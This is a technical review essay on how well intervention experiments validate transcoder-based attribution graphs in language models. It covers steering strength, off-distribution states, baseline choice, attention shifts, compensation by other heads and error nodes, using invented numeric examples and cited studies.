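The excess can compound over more layers, because each layer reacts to a change that is already too large. Birardi and Paulo add scaled decoder vectors at the downstream layers as the model runs, so their interventions may be stronger than the nominal multiplier of 20 suggests. Any extra strength matters little for their main measurement, which was whether the model's answer switched to the intended one, but it would matter a great deal for a test of effect sizes.

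Holding outputs fixed can also hide a feature's effect. If a patch covers layers 1 to 5, changing a layer 1 feature alters the input to layer 3, but the MLPs up to layer 5 cannot pass on their response. In the invented example, a patch that extends past C's layer would lower C by 3 and leave the logit unchanged. An analyst could easily conclude that C doesn't affect the logit, when the patch had overwritten C's effect.

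Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Analytics" act mainly through features in layer 13 and later that promote particular letters. The effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature should therefore level off as the end of the patch approaches layer 13, then shrink as the patch covers more of the later layers. A patch that ended at layer 16 might make a real path look weak.

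Iterative patching is an alternative that recomputes the features inside the range as the change spreads, so it includes indirect effects. But it computes these effects with the transcoder instead of the model's own MLPs, and errors can cascade through repeated encoding and decoding. Inside the range, it therefore mostly tests the replacement model against itself. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that having to choose a range makes it hard to measure "the entire effect" of a feature.

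### One feature with part of a role

As mentioned earlier, Ameisen and colleagues barely affected the output when they suppressed one supernode for the same acronym at −1, but did affect it at −5. That supernode, "say _A", promotes continuations with an A in the second position. It acts mostly through another supernode, "say DA", which promotes the two letters together. Suppressing "say DA" at −1 also had little effect on the logit for "DAG".

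The full graph gives reason to expect a weak result from "say _A". The edge between two supernodes sums the contributions of all the source's features, so a supernode with one feature, like "say _A", will often have weaker edges than one with six, like "say D_". A simplified diagram of boxes and arrows doesn't show this, so an analyst may expect every letter to matter equally.

Transcoders often divide a role among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of them. Features also became more specific as the CLT grew. Ablating one such feature removes only its share of the role. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, rejects single-feature ablation and instead pushes activations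 forwards and backwards along a feature's direction.

Ameisen and colleagues also often use strong interventions. They multiply a feature's activation by a negative number to suppress it, and they insert features that were inactive on the prompt at well above their typical activation. They suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph, but that the experiments capture those roles incompletely. For instance, a patch can miss part of a feature's output, or similar features outside the chosen supernode can stay active. Backup pathways may also partly compensate for the suppressed features.

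A variation on the invented example shows how a larger push on A can compensate for a similar feature that the analyst left alone. Suppose A has a twin with the same role and the same edge of 3, so that C starts at 7.5. Ablating both would bring C down to 1.5, but ablating A alone leaves it at 4.5. Setting A to −2, which is −1 times its original activation, changes its edge from 3 to −3 and brings C down to 1.5, the same value as ablating both.

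The graph's prediction also depends on the strength of the intervention. Multiplying an activation by −1 shifts it by twice its original value, and multiplying it by −5 shifts it by six times that value. If the response is linear, the effect on the logit at −5 should be three times the effect at −1. Checking that ratio would test the size of the effect as well as its direction.

### When a large push creates its own effect

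In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) object that large pushes can produce the expected result through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. They raise this about experiments in which Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by up to 15. Negative steering is open to the same objection because no text can give a transcoder feature a negative activation.

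In the invented example, suppose the underlying model has a neuron that lowers the logit only when the residual stream's value along A's direction is below −5. Ablating A sets this value to 0, and flipping A's sign sets it to −2, so neither activates the neuron. Multiplying A by −5 sets the value to −10, which does. The logit falls as predicted, but partly because of a neuron that has no effect on ordinary text.

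An intervention can produce an unnatural state even without a large multiplier. Grant and colleagues show that if a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining one coordinate from one state with the other coordinate from another can produce a state √2 × r from the centre, outside the disc. They found that several common interventions produce states outside the natural distribution. They call the departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Their examples of pernicious cases are synthetic, so they don't establish how often such cases occur in real language models.

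In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every test prompt but could fire when an intervention pushed later layers into an unusual state. They then switched the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them. One method they tested searches for the direction in the model's activations that best produces a desired answer. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she" and the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of this method's successes came mainly through those pathways.

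The results for the unmodified models were less concerning. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task did so, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the direction that carried the genuine signal. The check may also miss pathways that combine neurons in unusual ways while keeping each neuron within its normal range. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways, the check did not detect them reliably.

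None of these interventions used transcoder features. An attribution graph supplies the direction to test, so analysts don't usually search for one and should be less likely to find a hidden pathway by accident. But they often search over strengths and layers. The effect of steering tends to set in sharply at some strength, so Birardi and Paulo's search looks for successes around that point. Their random controls rule out the strength of the push alone as the explanation, but cannot show whether the right features, pushed 20 times as hard, act through their usual pathway.

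Steering creates unnatural states and its strength is set by convention, so *Many Are My Names* interprets only the direction and consistency of steering effects, and doesn't analyse how they vary with strength.

### What replaces the original value

An analyst can remove a feature's information by setting its activation to zero, or by replacing the activation with its average over other prompts or its value on one particular prompt. These interventions measure different effects, and an edge in an attribution graph directly predicts only the effect of setting the activation to zero.

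In the invented example, if A's average activation on similar prompts is 1.6, against 2 on this one, replacing A with its average lowers C by only 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, instead of the 3 from ablating it. A feature E with an activation of 1, a virtual weight of 1 and an average of 0 would lower C by 1 under either intervention. A therefore has three times as much effect as E under ablation, but less than E under replacement with the average. Someone who compared the edges with the replacement results would think that the graph had the order wrong.

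*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much this kind of mismatch can matter in a model of fruit fly motion vision. It attributes that model's behaviour to connections between cell types, so its figures do not carry over directly to transcoder features in language models. The model has only 604 classes of connection, so Dhawan could test every one, in ten trained versions of the model and for two behaviours. Each test replaced a connection's current with zero, with an average from other stimuli, or with the current from a different stimulus.

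Edge attribution patching, the main attribution method, estimates each effect from the slope of the output at the undisturbed state. For ablation, it multiplies the slope by the whole current. For replacement with an average, the matching estimate first subtracts the average from the current, as in the calculation for A and E. Dhawan compared both estimates with the effects measured when the current was replaced with its average.

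| Attribution computed for | Spearman correlation with measured effects | Score for picking out the 20 most important connections (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with zero | 0.126 | 0.933 |
| Replacement with the average | 0.872 | 0.970 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the mismatched attributions still found most of the important connections, but they failed to rank the effects across all 604 connections. Even among the connections with the largest effects, the correlation was only 0.132, against 0.783 for the matched attributions, so noise among tiny effects does not explain the failure. Matching helped less with a second method, integrated gradients, whose average correlation rose from about 0.06 to 0.48.

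To correct the prediction for a direct edge in an attribution graph, the analyst multiplies the virtual weight by the actual change in activation instead of using the edge's value. A feature that was inactive on the prompt has no edges to correct, so an analyst who inserts California features into a prompt about Dallas can't predict their effects from the Dallas graph alone.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence on the intervention into its definition of faithfulness, which has two parts. Agreement requires the attribution to predict the observed effects of a specified family of interventions to within a set tolerance. Validity requires the model's training to have prepared it for the altered states that those interventions create. Edits to a concept inside the model must therefore use values that are within the observed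 range or sampled from real values.

Suppressing "say _A" at either −1 or −5 fails the validity condition because both give the feature a negative activation. Setting it to zero (ablation) at least keeps it within its observed range, although ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for such edits. Madsen and colleagues train their own model with human-readable concepts built in, partly to make valid interventions possible. Few tests of attribution graphs fully meet their standard, but a failed prediction at −5 is still weaker evidence against a graph than the same failure under ablation.

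### Predictions that come from the label

An analyst can also use a feature's label to make a prediction that doesn't follow from the graph. Madsen and colleagues separate the accuracy of labels from the accuracy of predicted effects, using the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. An attribution could correctly predict the effect of changing this variable even though the label describes only part of what the variable encodes.

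Ameisen and colleagues made a mistake of this kind when studying addition. They thought a feature detected sums ending in 5 ("sum = _5") because of what followed it in sample texts. It actually detects a pair of inputs, one ending in 6 and the other in 9, so its correct label is "_6 + _9". The confusion is understandable because the feature also directly promotes answers ending in 5.

The feature should be inactive on 27 + 38, which makes 65, so suppressing it there would do nothing, although someone relying on the wrong label would expect the model's answer to change. This result would not contradict the graph for 36 + 59, because that graph's edges come from the feature's encoder and decoder vectors and would be the same under any label.

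The way features add up their inputs also rules out the wrong label, a general detector of sums ending in 5, for any feature that reads the two numbers directly. Such a feature's preactivation is a constant plus one amount for each number, so its values for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 must have the same total as its values for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9. If the first two values both exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too, so the feature also fires on a sum ending in 4 or 6. Detecting only sums ending in 5 therefore needs an intermediate step, which features such as "_6 + _9" provide.

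Ameisen and colleagues could correct the label because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most features have no such complete list of inputs, and the researchers expect much worse labelling errors, for example, among the dozens of features related to refusing requests.

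## What happens when attention patterns shift?

An intervention that makes the model attend to different tokens can contradict an attribution graph, even if it is well designed and compared with the right prediction. Every edge between two token positions includes attention weights from the run without the intervention. If the intervention changes those weights in the underlying model, the graph's prediction still uses the original weights.

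### From features to attention weights

An attention head gives a score to every position it can draw on. The score depends on the residual stream at the position doing the attending (the query position) and at the position receiving the attention (the key position). Leaving out a constant scaling factor:

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the two streams, and W_QK is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either stream while the other stays fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this property to trace scores back to features. They write each stream as a sum of feature vectors plus a bias and a reconstruction error, then multiply out the product:

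score(q, k) = Σ a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms involving biases and errors

The a's are feature activations at the query position, the b's are feature activations at the key position, and the v's are the features' vectors. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the full list of terms is the score's QK attribution.

A softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights:

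attention(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σ exp(score(q, m)), summed over all positions m

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so one position can gain attention only if others lose it. Finally, the head multiplies what its OV circuit copies from each position by that position's weight. The attribution graph includes this last step but replaces the earlier steps with the recorded weights.

This arithmetic makes shifts in attention hard to guess from a graph for two reasons. First, the contributions come from pairs of features. If a query feature and a key feature together add 1 to a score, ablating either one removes 1, and ablating both also removes 1, not 2. Second, the softmax makes some heads far more sensitive than others. Adding 1 to a score raises a weight of 0.5 to 0.731, but a weight of 0.99 only to 0.996. Interventions therefore disturb a head most easily when it divides its attention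 between several tokens.

### The running example with attention free

In the invented example, A's contribution to C's preactivation is its activation times the attention weight times the OV effect, or 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If an analyst raises A's activation to 4 with attention frozen, the contribution rises by 3, to 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6.

Now suppose A also affects where the head attends, with each extra unit of A adding 0.5 to the attention score at A's position. Raising A from 2 to 4 then raises the score by 1, and the attention weight goes from 0.5 to 0.731. A's contribution becomes 4 × 0.731 × 3 ≈ 8.8, a rise of about 5.8. If C's other inputs stay the same, the logit rises by 4.6 instead of the 2.4 that the graph predicts.

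| Activation of A (invented example) | Attention weight when free | A's contribution to C, attention frozen | A's contribution to C, attention free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.731 | 6 | 8.8 |
| 2 (original value) | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −3 | −0.7 |
| −10 | 0.002 | −15 | −0.1 |

Ablation removes the same amount in both columns, because a feature with zero activation contributes nothing at any attention weight. The graph can still be wrong about C as a whole, because when A's position loses attention, the other positions' total weight rises from 0.5 to 0.731, which makes anything they carry to C about 46% stronger.

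Negative steering gives more confusing results, because a stronger intervention can have a smaller effect. With attention frozen, multiplying A by −5 lowers C's preactivation three times as much as multiplying it by −1. With attention free, multiplying A by −5 makes the head almost stop attending to A's position, so C's preactivation falls by only 3.1, compared with 3.7 for −1. An analyst might conclude that the graph exaggerated the edge from A to C, even though the edge correctly predicts the effect of ablating A.

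A feature can also affect C without an edge to it. Suppose a feature F on the final token writes nothing that C detects but adds 1 to the score for A's position. Ablating F lowers the attention weight to 0.269 and A's contribution to 1.6. C loses 1.4, although the graph predicts no change.

Shifts in real heads can be larger than these. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined individual attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a text about a trip to Zambia that mentions Ivory Coast once. One head attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, and replacing it with the Zambian capital, Lusaka, lowered it to 0.10. The median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. These tests changed the text rather than a feature, but they show how much the weight can depend on one concept at the query position.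 Any edge running through that head would shrink by a factor of about 11 when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast".

The word "a" mattered because an earlier head had copied information to it from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, writing the Zambia features that the later head's QK circuit detected. An intervention on one token can therefore change attention to a second by changing what an earlier head copies to the second, an effect that isn't apparent from the tokens alone.

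### Prompts where attention decides the answer

Attention patterns are sometimes so central to a computation that the graph omits the part an analyst most wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues report many such cases and say the graphs for them are essentially useless.

In one example, the prompt describes a fondness for visits to Aunt Sally, then breaks off in its second sentence just after another "Aunt", and Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features that promote "Sally" and to the logit. These edges correctly show that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that name instead of some other word. Earlier research on small transformers found that the usual mechanism is induction, in which an attention head matches the current token to an earlier occurrence and attends to the token that followed it. The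 graph for Haiku includes the copying of "Sally" but not the matching of the second "Aunt" to the first.

A more serious problem arises with a multiple-choice question that asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph attributes the answer "B" to features on and just after the letter B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark the correct option. Activating them on option C makes the model answer "C", but not if the attention patterns are frozen. The features evidently act by changing where the model attends, so an analyst who relied on the graph would have no reason to expect the answer to change.

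The acronym prompt for the 18-layer model, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", may be a third case. In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns. For example, the model might match "National" to the N already written to find where the remaining words begin. Their interventions held attention fixed, so they could not test this. If the suspicion is right, suppressing the "National" features while letting attention change should damage the answer much more than the graph implies.

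Nobody knows what share of prompts are like this, though Ameisen and colleagues expect a wide variety of them. They also say they focused their case studies on behaviours where attention was not central. This is another reason to be cautious about the success rate of published case studies, which leave out many of the prompts on which the graphs would do worst.

### Why validation experiments hold attention fixed

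When Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs, they froze attention patterns in the underlying model too, keeping them as they were in the undisturbed run. They did this both when suppressing features in case studies and when comparing the two models layer by layer.

Freezing attention makes sense because the edges describe only what features contribute through fixed attention patterns, and a test of the edges should exclude other effects. If attention were free to change in the example, A's contribution to C would rise by 5.8, and the analyst could not tell from that number alone whether the graph had the OV part of the edge right. Freezing attention isolates that part. It also follows a long-standing approach to studying transformers, in which researchers first explain what a model does given its attention patterns and then explain the patterns separately.

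Because the test holds attention patterns fixed, it cannot detect any failure caused by a shift in attention. In the example, the experiment would produce exactly the predicted rise of 3 and confirm the edge, while the unrestricted model would respond almost twice as strongly. The experiment would also make F appear to have no effect on C. A successful test supports a claim about how information flows through fixed patterns, but it is much weaker evidence of how changing the feature would affect a model running normally.

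Freezing attention also rules out attention shifts as a cause of the errors that Ameisen and colleagues found, so some other difference between the models must have caused them.

Some validations let attention change, including Birardi and Paulo's answer swaps and the ablations in *DifFRACT*. The *DifFRACT* graphs still treat attention weights as constants, and the paper leaves tracing those weights to features for future work, as a separate, harder problem. Any disagreement caused by shifting attention therefore affects the paper's correlations between influence and effect. Hanna and colleagues also warn that transcoder graphs often miss features relevant to attention.

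Attention does not always matter this much. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) changed the behaviour of models from three families by adding a fixed vector to their activations. Freezing every attention score made this steering only 8.83% less effective. This may be partly because they added the vector at every token position. Ignoring normalization and positional encoding, the same change at every key position adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which leaves the attention weights after the softmax unchanged. A change to one feature at one position can shift the scores by different amounts, so their result may understate how much attention matters when analysts test an attribution graph.

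### Tracing the pattern back to features

QK attributions can explain a head's scores, but a model has many heads, and an analyst needs to know which of them matter for a given edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate each head's loading, the part of the edge that the head carries. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the loading of head h is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

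The matrices V_h and O_h make up the head's OV circuit, and p_s and p_t are the positions of the two features. An analyst picks an edge, finds the heads with the highest loadings, and reads the QK attributions for those heads at those two positions.

Tracing an edge to the attention heads that carry it is hard in a graph built from transcoders, because an edge can skip many layers and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers skipped. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so no path along an edge passes through more than one head. However, this makes attributions through the MLPs nonlinear, so they may be harder to interpret or valid only very close to the original prompt. Two alternatives that replaced or decomposed the attention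 output accumulated more error across layers, and error nodes dominated the attributions.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combine a general preference for names with a more specific match to the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. The heads could still copy everything on the token if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This intervention changed only the attention scores, so it would have had no effect if attention had been frozen.

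The attributions also show how the "Sally" token gets its label. An earlier group of heads copies information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Their scores come mainly from matches between features for first names and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

For the multiple-choice question, the QK attributions confirmed part of what Ameisen and colleagues had guessed. The relevant heads tend to attend to content marked by the "correct answer" features, and attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues checked this by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to option A or C. They could not establish how the model assigned the features to a particular option, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

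Which head an edge passes through can matter as much as the features at either end. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features behind the answer, and the differences between the two sets of inputs do not explain the different answers. However, the edges pass through different heads. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the color fits, while discordance heads attend to it when the color does not.

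For the yellow question, suppressing a "yellow" feature and boosting a "red" one in the query input to both groups of heads made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more. The answer changed to "No", even at moderate intervention strengths. A graph for the original question would not predict this change, because the discordance heads contribute little to the answer until their attention shifts.

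Even a correct explanation of an attention score may be incomplete. When the aunt's name is "Mary Sue", one contribution to the relevant scores comes from matching "Mary" to the token that follows an earlier "Mary", and another comes from matching features for the names of aunts and uncles. These contributions are largely independent, and a general bias toward names adds to both. Removing one may leave enough of the score for the head to keep attending to the right place. An analyst who expected the copying to stop would see a contradiction, even though the pair of features did contribute as described.

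### Other heads can take over

Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer that had not been attending to it starts to do so. This would be a form of self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for an ablated one.

Kamath and colleagues have some evidence that other attention heads compensate when some heads are altered. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not altering, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect. Freezing only prevented the other heads' patterns from changing, so those changes must have been working against the intervention. The result does not identify which heads compensated or show that each was previously inactive, and they leave a closer study to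 future work. It also comes from one kind of behaviour, so other prompts may show much more or much less compensation.

In the invented example, suppose the analyst prevents the head from attending to A's position without changing A. A's contribution to C should fall from 3 to 0. But if a second head with the same OV strength, which normally gives that position no weight, now gives it a weight of 0.3, that head restores 2 × 0.3 × 3 = 1.8, and C falls by only 1.2.

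| Fall in C's preactivation after blocking the first head (invented example) | Second head |
|---|---|
| 3 | Pattern frozen |
| 1.2 | Pattern free to change |

Freezing attention in a validation experiment removes two kinds of contradiction with the graph. It hides effects that run through QK circuits, and it blocks compensation that would weaken the effects the graph predicts. A measured effect can therefore match the predicted size partly because the experiment stopped the rest of the model from responding.

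### Competition and other gaps

QK attributions explain a position's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. In the invented example, raising the score of a competing position by 1 lowers the attention to A's position from 0.5 to 0.269, although the QK attribution for A's position is unchanged. Explaining the weight therefore requires looking at every position that could have received attention. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions for all of these positions, including negative contributions that keep attention away from a token, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter.

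Nine months later, Luger and colleagues had still studied only one pair of positions at a time. They point out that a head could attend to one kind of token whenever it is present and to a second kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. Suppressing the preferred token would then shift the head's attention to the second kind. An analyst who had traced only the original connection would have no reason to expect this shift, and Luger and colleagues say that any such logic "would be invisible to us".

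Attention also depends on token positions, which the features may not capture. Many models rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on where the tokens are, so part of the attention score comes from information that is not in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues ignored position in their account of "Aunt Sally". If a text mentioned several aunts, the model would presumably favour the most recent, but their account does not explain how.

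An explanation of one attention weight also can't be assumed to hold for others. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens into which Haiku splits a year, so that "776" attends to "1" in 1776. The features in the QK attributions suggested that the head would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. This limit wasn't visible in the attributions for individual years, so a prediction based on them about the effect of changing the year to 1990 would have been wrong.

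The multiple-choice head is less specialised than the original case study suggested. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It seems to help the model repeat earlier content by finding the item that is about to come up, for instance when classifying sentiment or following a dialogue. Features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Boosting one of those other features might therefore redirect the head, even though the feature's label has nothing to do with multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general behaviour, but they don't have a description of it precise enough to test.

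### Graphs that include attention

Several newer methods aim to make attention easier to trace. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* looks in a few dimensions of the residual stream for signals with a provable causal connection to attention patterns. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds query and key features without training a sparse autoencoder, so its results don't depend on an autoencoder's errors.

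Another approach is to train the model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does with GPT-2. Across ten pruned attribution graphs, the connections that accounted for 90% of an edge's attribution used, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. That leaves far fewer attention weights to explain. But the resulting graphs describe the retrained model, so they cannot be used to explain why an intervention on the original model failed.

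For its graphs with attention nodes, OpenMOSS instead leaves the model unchanged and replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs in the copy. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a version in which each attention node lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention. An analyst can then see a candidate reason for an attention pattern in the graph, whereas the original design shows only the pattern's effects.

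The nodes come from Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), a substitute for attention layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* to separate behaviours that are spread over several heads. Lorsa learns its own QK circuits instead of using the model's, so the listed features explain why Lorsa attends to a token. They explain the underlying model's attention only if that model's heads respond to the same features. Testing this requires intervening without freezing the underlying model's attention, because freezing it would again hide any disagreement between the two.

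## How much of the effect passes through error nodes?

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so in an attribution graph none of an intervention's effect passes through them. Each error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder missed. In the underlying model, the MLP computes that part from the same input as the rest of its output, so an intervention that changes the input can change that part too, and some of the effect can pass through it.

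Analysts can't freeze the errors in both models as they do with attention patterns, because the underlying model has no separate error component. Freezing the MLP's whole output instead would also block the effects that the graph predicts.

### Exact on one prompt

For a per-layer transcoder T, the error at a given input x is

e(x) = MLP(x) − T(x)

Let x₀ be the MLP's input on the original prompt and x₁ its input after an intervention. The local replacement model always adds e(x₀), so the two models give these outputs:

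| | Original prompt | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | T(x₀) + e(x₀) | T(x₁) + e(x₁) |
| Local replacement model | T(x₀) + e(x₀) | T(x₁) + e(x₀) |

The outputs match exactly on the original prompt, however inaccurate the transcoder is. After the intervention, they differ by the change in the transcoder's error, e(x₁) − e(x₀). The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends on how much the error changes, not on how large it was on the original prompt.

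In the invented example, the error node adds 1 to C's preactivation, and the graph's prediction keeps that contribution at 1 after the analyst ablates A. Suppose part of the error comes from a response of the MLP to A that no transcoder feature represents. Ablating A then lowers the true error term from 1 to 0.4. With 0.5 from the embedding, C's preactivation falls to 0.9, below its threshold of 1, so C switches off.

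| True error term after ablating A (invented example) | C's preactivation | C's activation | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as the graph assumes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

In the second row, the logit falls 1.5 times as much as the graph predicts. The error can also move the other way and make the intervention look too weak, as in the last row. An analyst who sees only the fall in the logit cannot tell that an error node was responsible.

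### How large the errors are

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, about half the 22% error of their largest Haiku CLT. The 18-layer model's CLT had an average of 88 active features per token.

More recent CLTs still leave large errors. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and the best one left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical error is about half as large (√0.27 ≈ 0.52) as the typical deviation of an MLP's output from its average.

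The errors also vary across layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the CLT use more of its features in the middle layers reduced the error there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The effects of an intervention on an early feature must therefore pass through the layers that the CLT reproduces worst before they reach the output.

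### Completeness and replacement

Reconstruction error measures how much of the MLP outputs is missing, but some of what is missing may not affect the answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores based on influence, each from 0 to 1.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the logit that starts at the embeddings and passes only through features. Every path traced back from the logit ends at either an embedding or an error node, so the rest of the influence starts at error nodes. The completeness score is less strict. For each node, it takes the share of the total incoming edge weight, in absolute value, that comes from non-error nodes. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the logit.

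Suppose that in the invented example A gets half its input from an error node and half from embeddings. C gets 67% of its input from A, 11% from an embedding and 22% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.11 = 0.44. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes. That share is 0.78 for C, with a weight of 1, and 0.5 for A, with a weight of 0.67, so the average over these two nodes is 0.67. Completeness counts all of C's input from A as non-error input, while the replacement score excludes the half that originates in A's error node.

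Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for two graphs of the same prompt, a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone". The table also includes the average scores for Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT over 100 prompts. Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because Zhuo and colleagues used a different model and different prompts.

| Graph | Completeness | Replacement | Influence that starts at error nodes |
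|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, 18-layer model, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| PLT, 18-layer model, same prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |
| CLT, Qwen3-8B-Base, average | 0.90 | 0.62 | 38% |

The CLT and PLT graphs have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because paths through PLTs are longer. In another pair of graphs, the average path from an embedding to the logit had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. A path with an 80% chance of avoiding error nodes at each of 2.3 steps has about a 60% chance of avoiding them entirely. With a 78% chance at each of 3.7 steps, it has about a 40% chance. These results are close to the actual replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt and the match may be partly luck.

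Pruning makes the graph an analyst reads even less complete, because it also removes features. When Ameisen and colleagues counted pruned nodes as errors for one acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the default 55. But pruned features remain in the local replacement model and can respond to an intervention there, so an analyst can recover their effects by running that model, which is not possible for errors.

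### What a high score leaves open

Both scores measure how much the error nodes contribute before any intervention, but how accurately the graph predicts an intervention's effect depends on how much that contribution changes. In the example, the error node initially supplied only 22% of C's input, yet when the error term fell to 0.4, the predicted fall in the logit was much too small. A graph with a low replacement score could still predict an intervention well if the errors stayed nearly constant.

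*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tests the edges with interventions and separately uses the two scores to measure how much of the computation the features cover. Both scores rose as conversations went from two turns to six. The increase may reflect longer conversations spreading the computation over more features, and it doesn't imply that the edges became more accurate.

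A graph can also get a higher replacement score just by having more active features. Zhuo and colleagues compared four kinds of CLT, and the one with the worst reconstruction, which left 32% of variance unexplained, had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features (452 per token, against 360 or fewer for the others), which gave influence more routes that avoid error nodes.

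Ameisen and colleagues' own tests are the best evidence that the scores don't determine how well a graph predicts interventions. Moving from PLTs to CLTs raised both scores more than any other change, and enlarging the CLTs raised them further, but neither step clearly improved the layer-by-layer predictions described earlier. Reducing the error nodes' share of influence was not enough to fix whatever limits those predictions.

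### A refusal with no visible cause

Error nodes sometimes hide everything an analyst wants to explain. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Haiku refuses a malware request that the user disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Features related to refusal are active at the start of the reply, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

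They suggest that the CLT did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. An analyst could still test the last part of the graph by suppressing the refusal features and checking how the reply changes, but there is little to test before that. If the analyst suppressed one of the few features active on the scrambled words, the graph would predict almost no effect on the refusal features, because most of the refusal features' input traces back to constants. In the underlying model, the computation missing from the graph might respond strongly to that suppression.

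### What the errors contain

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggests that their errors have a good deal of structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2025) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the SAE error vector and more than 90% of its norm, or length. An error that depends on the activation this regularly probably changes when an intervention changes the activation. Holding errors constant might do little harm on average if they were random noise, but it is more likely to matter when they have this structure.

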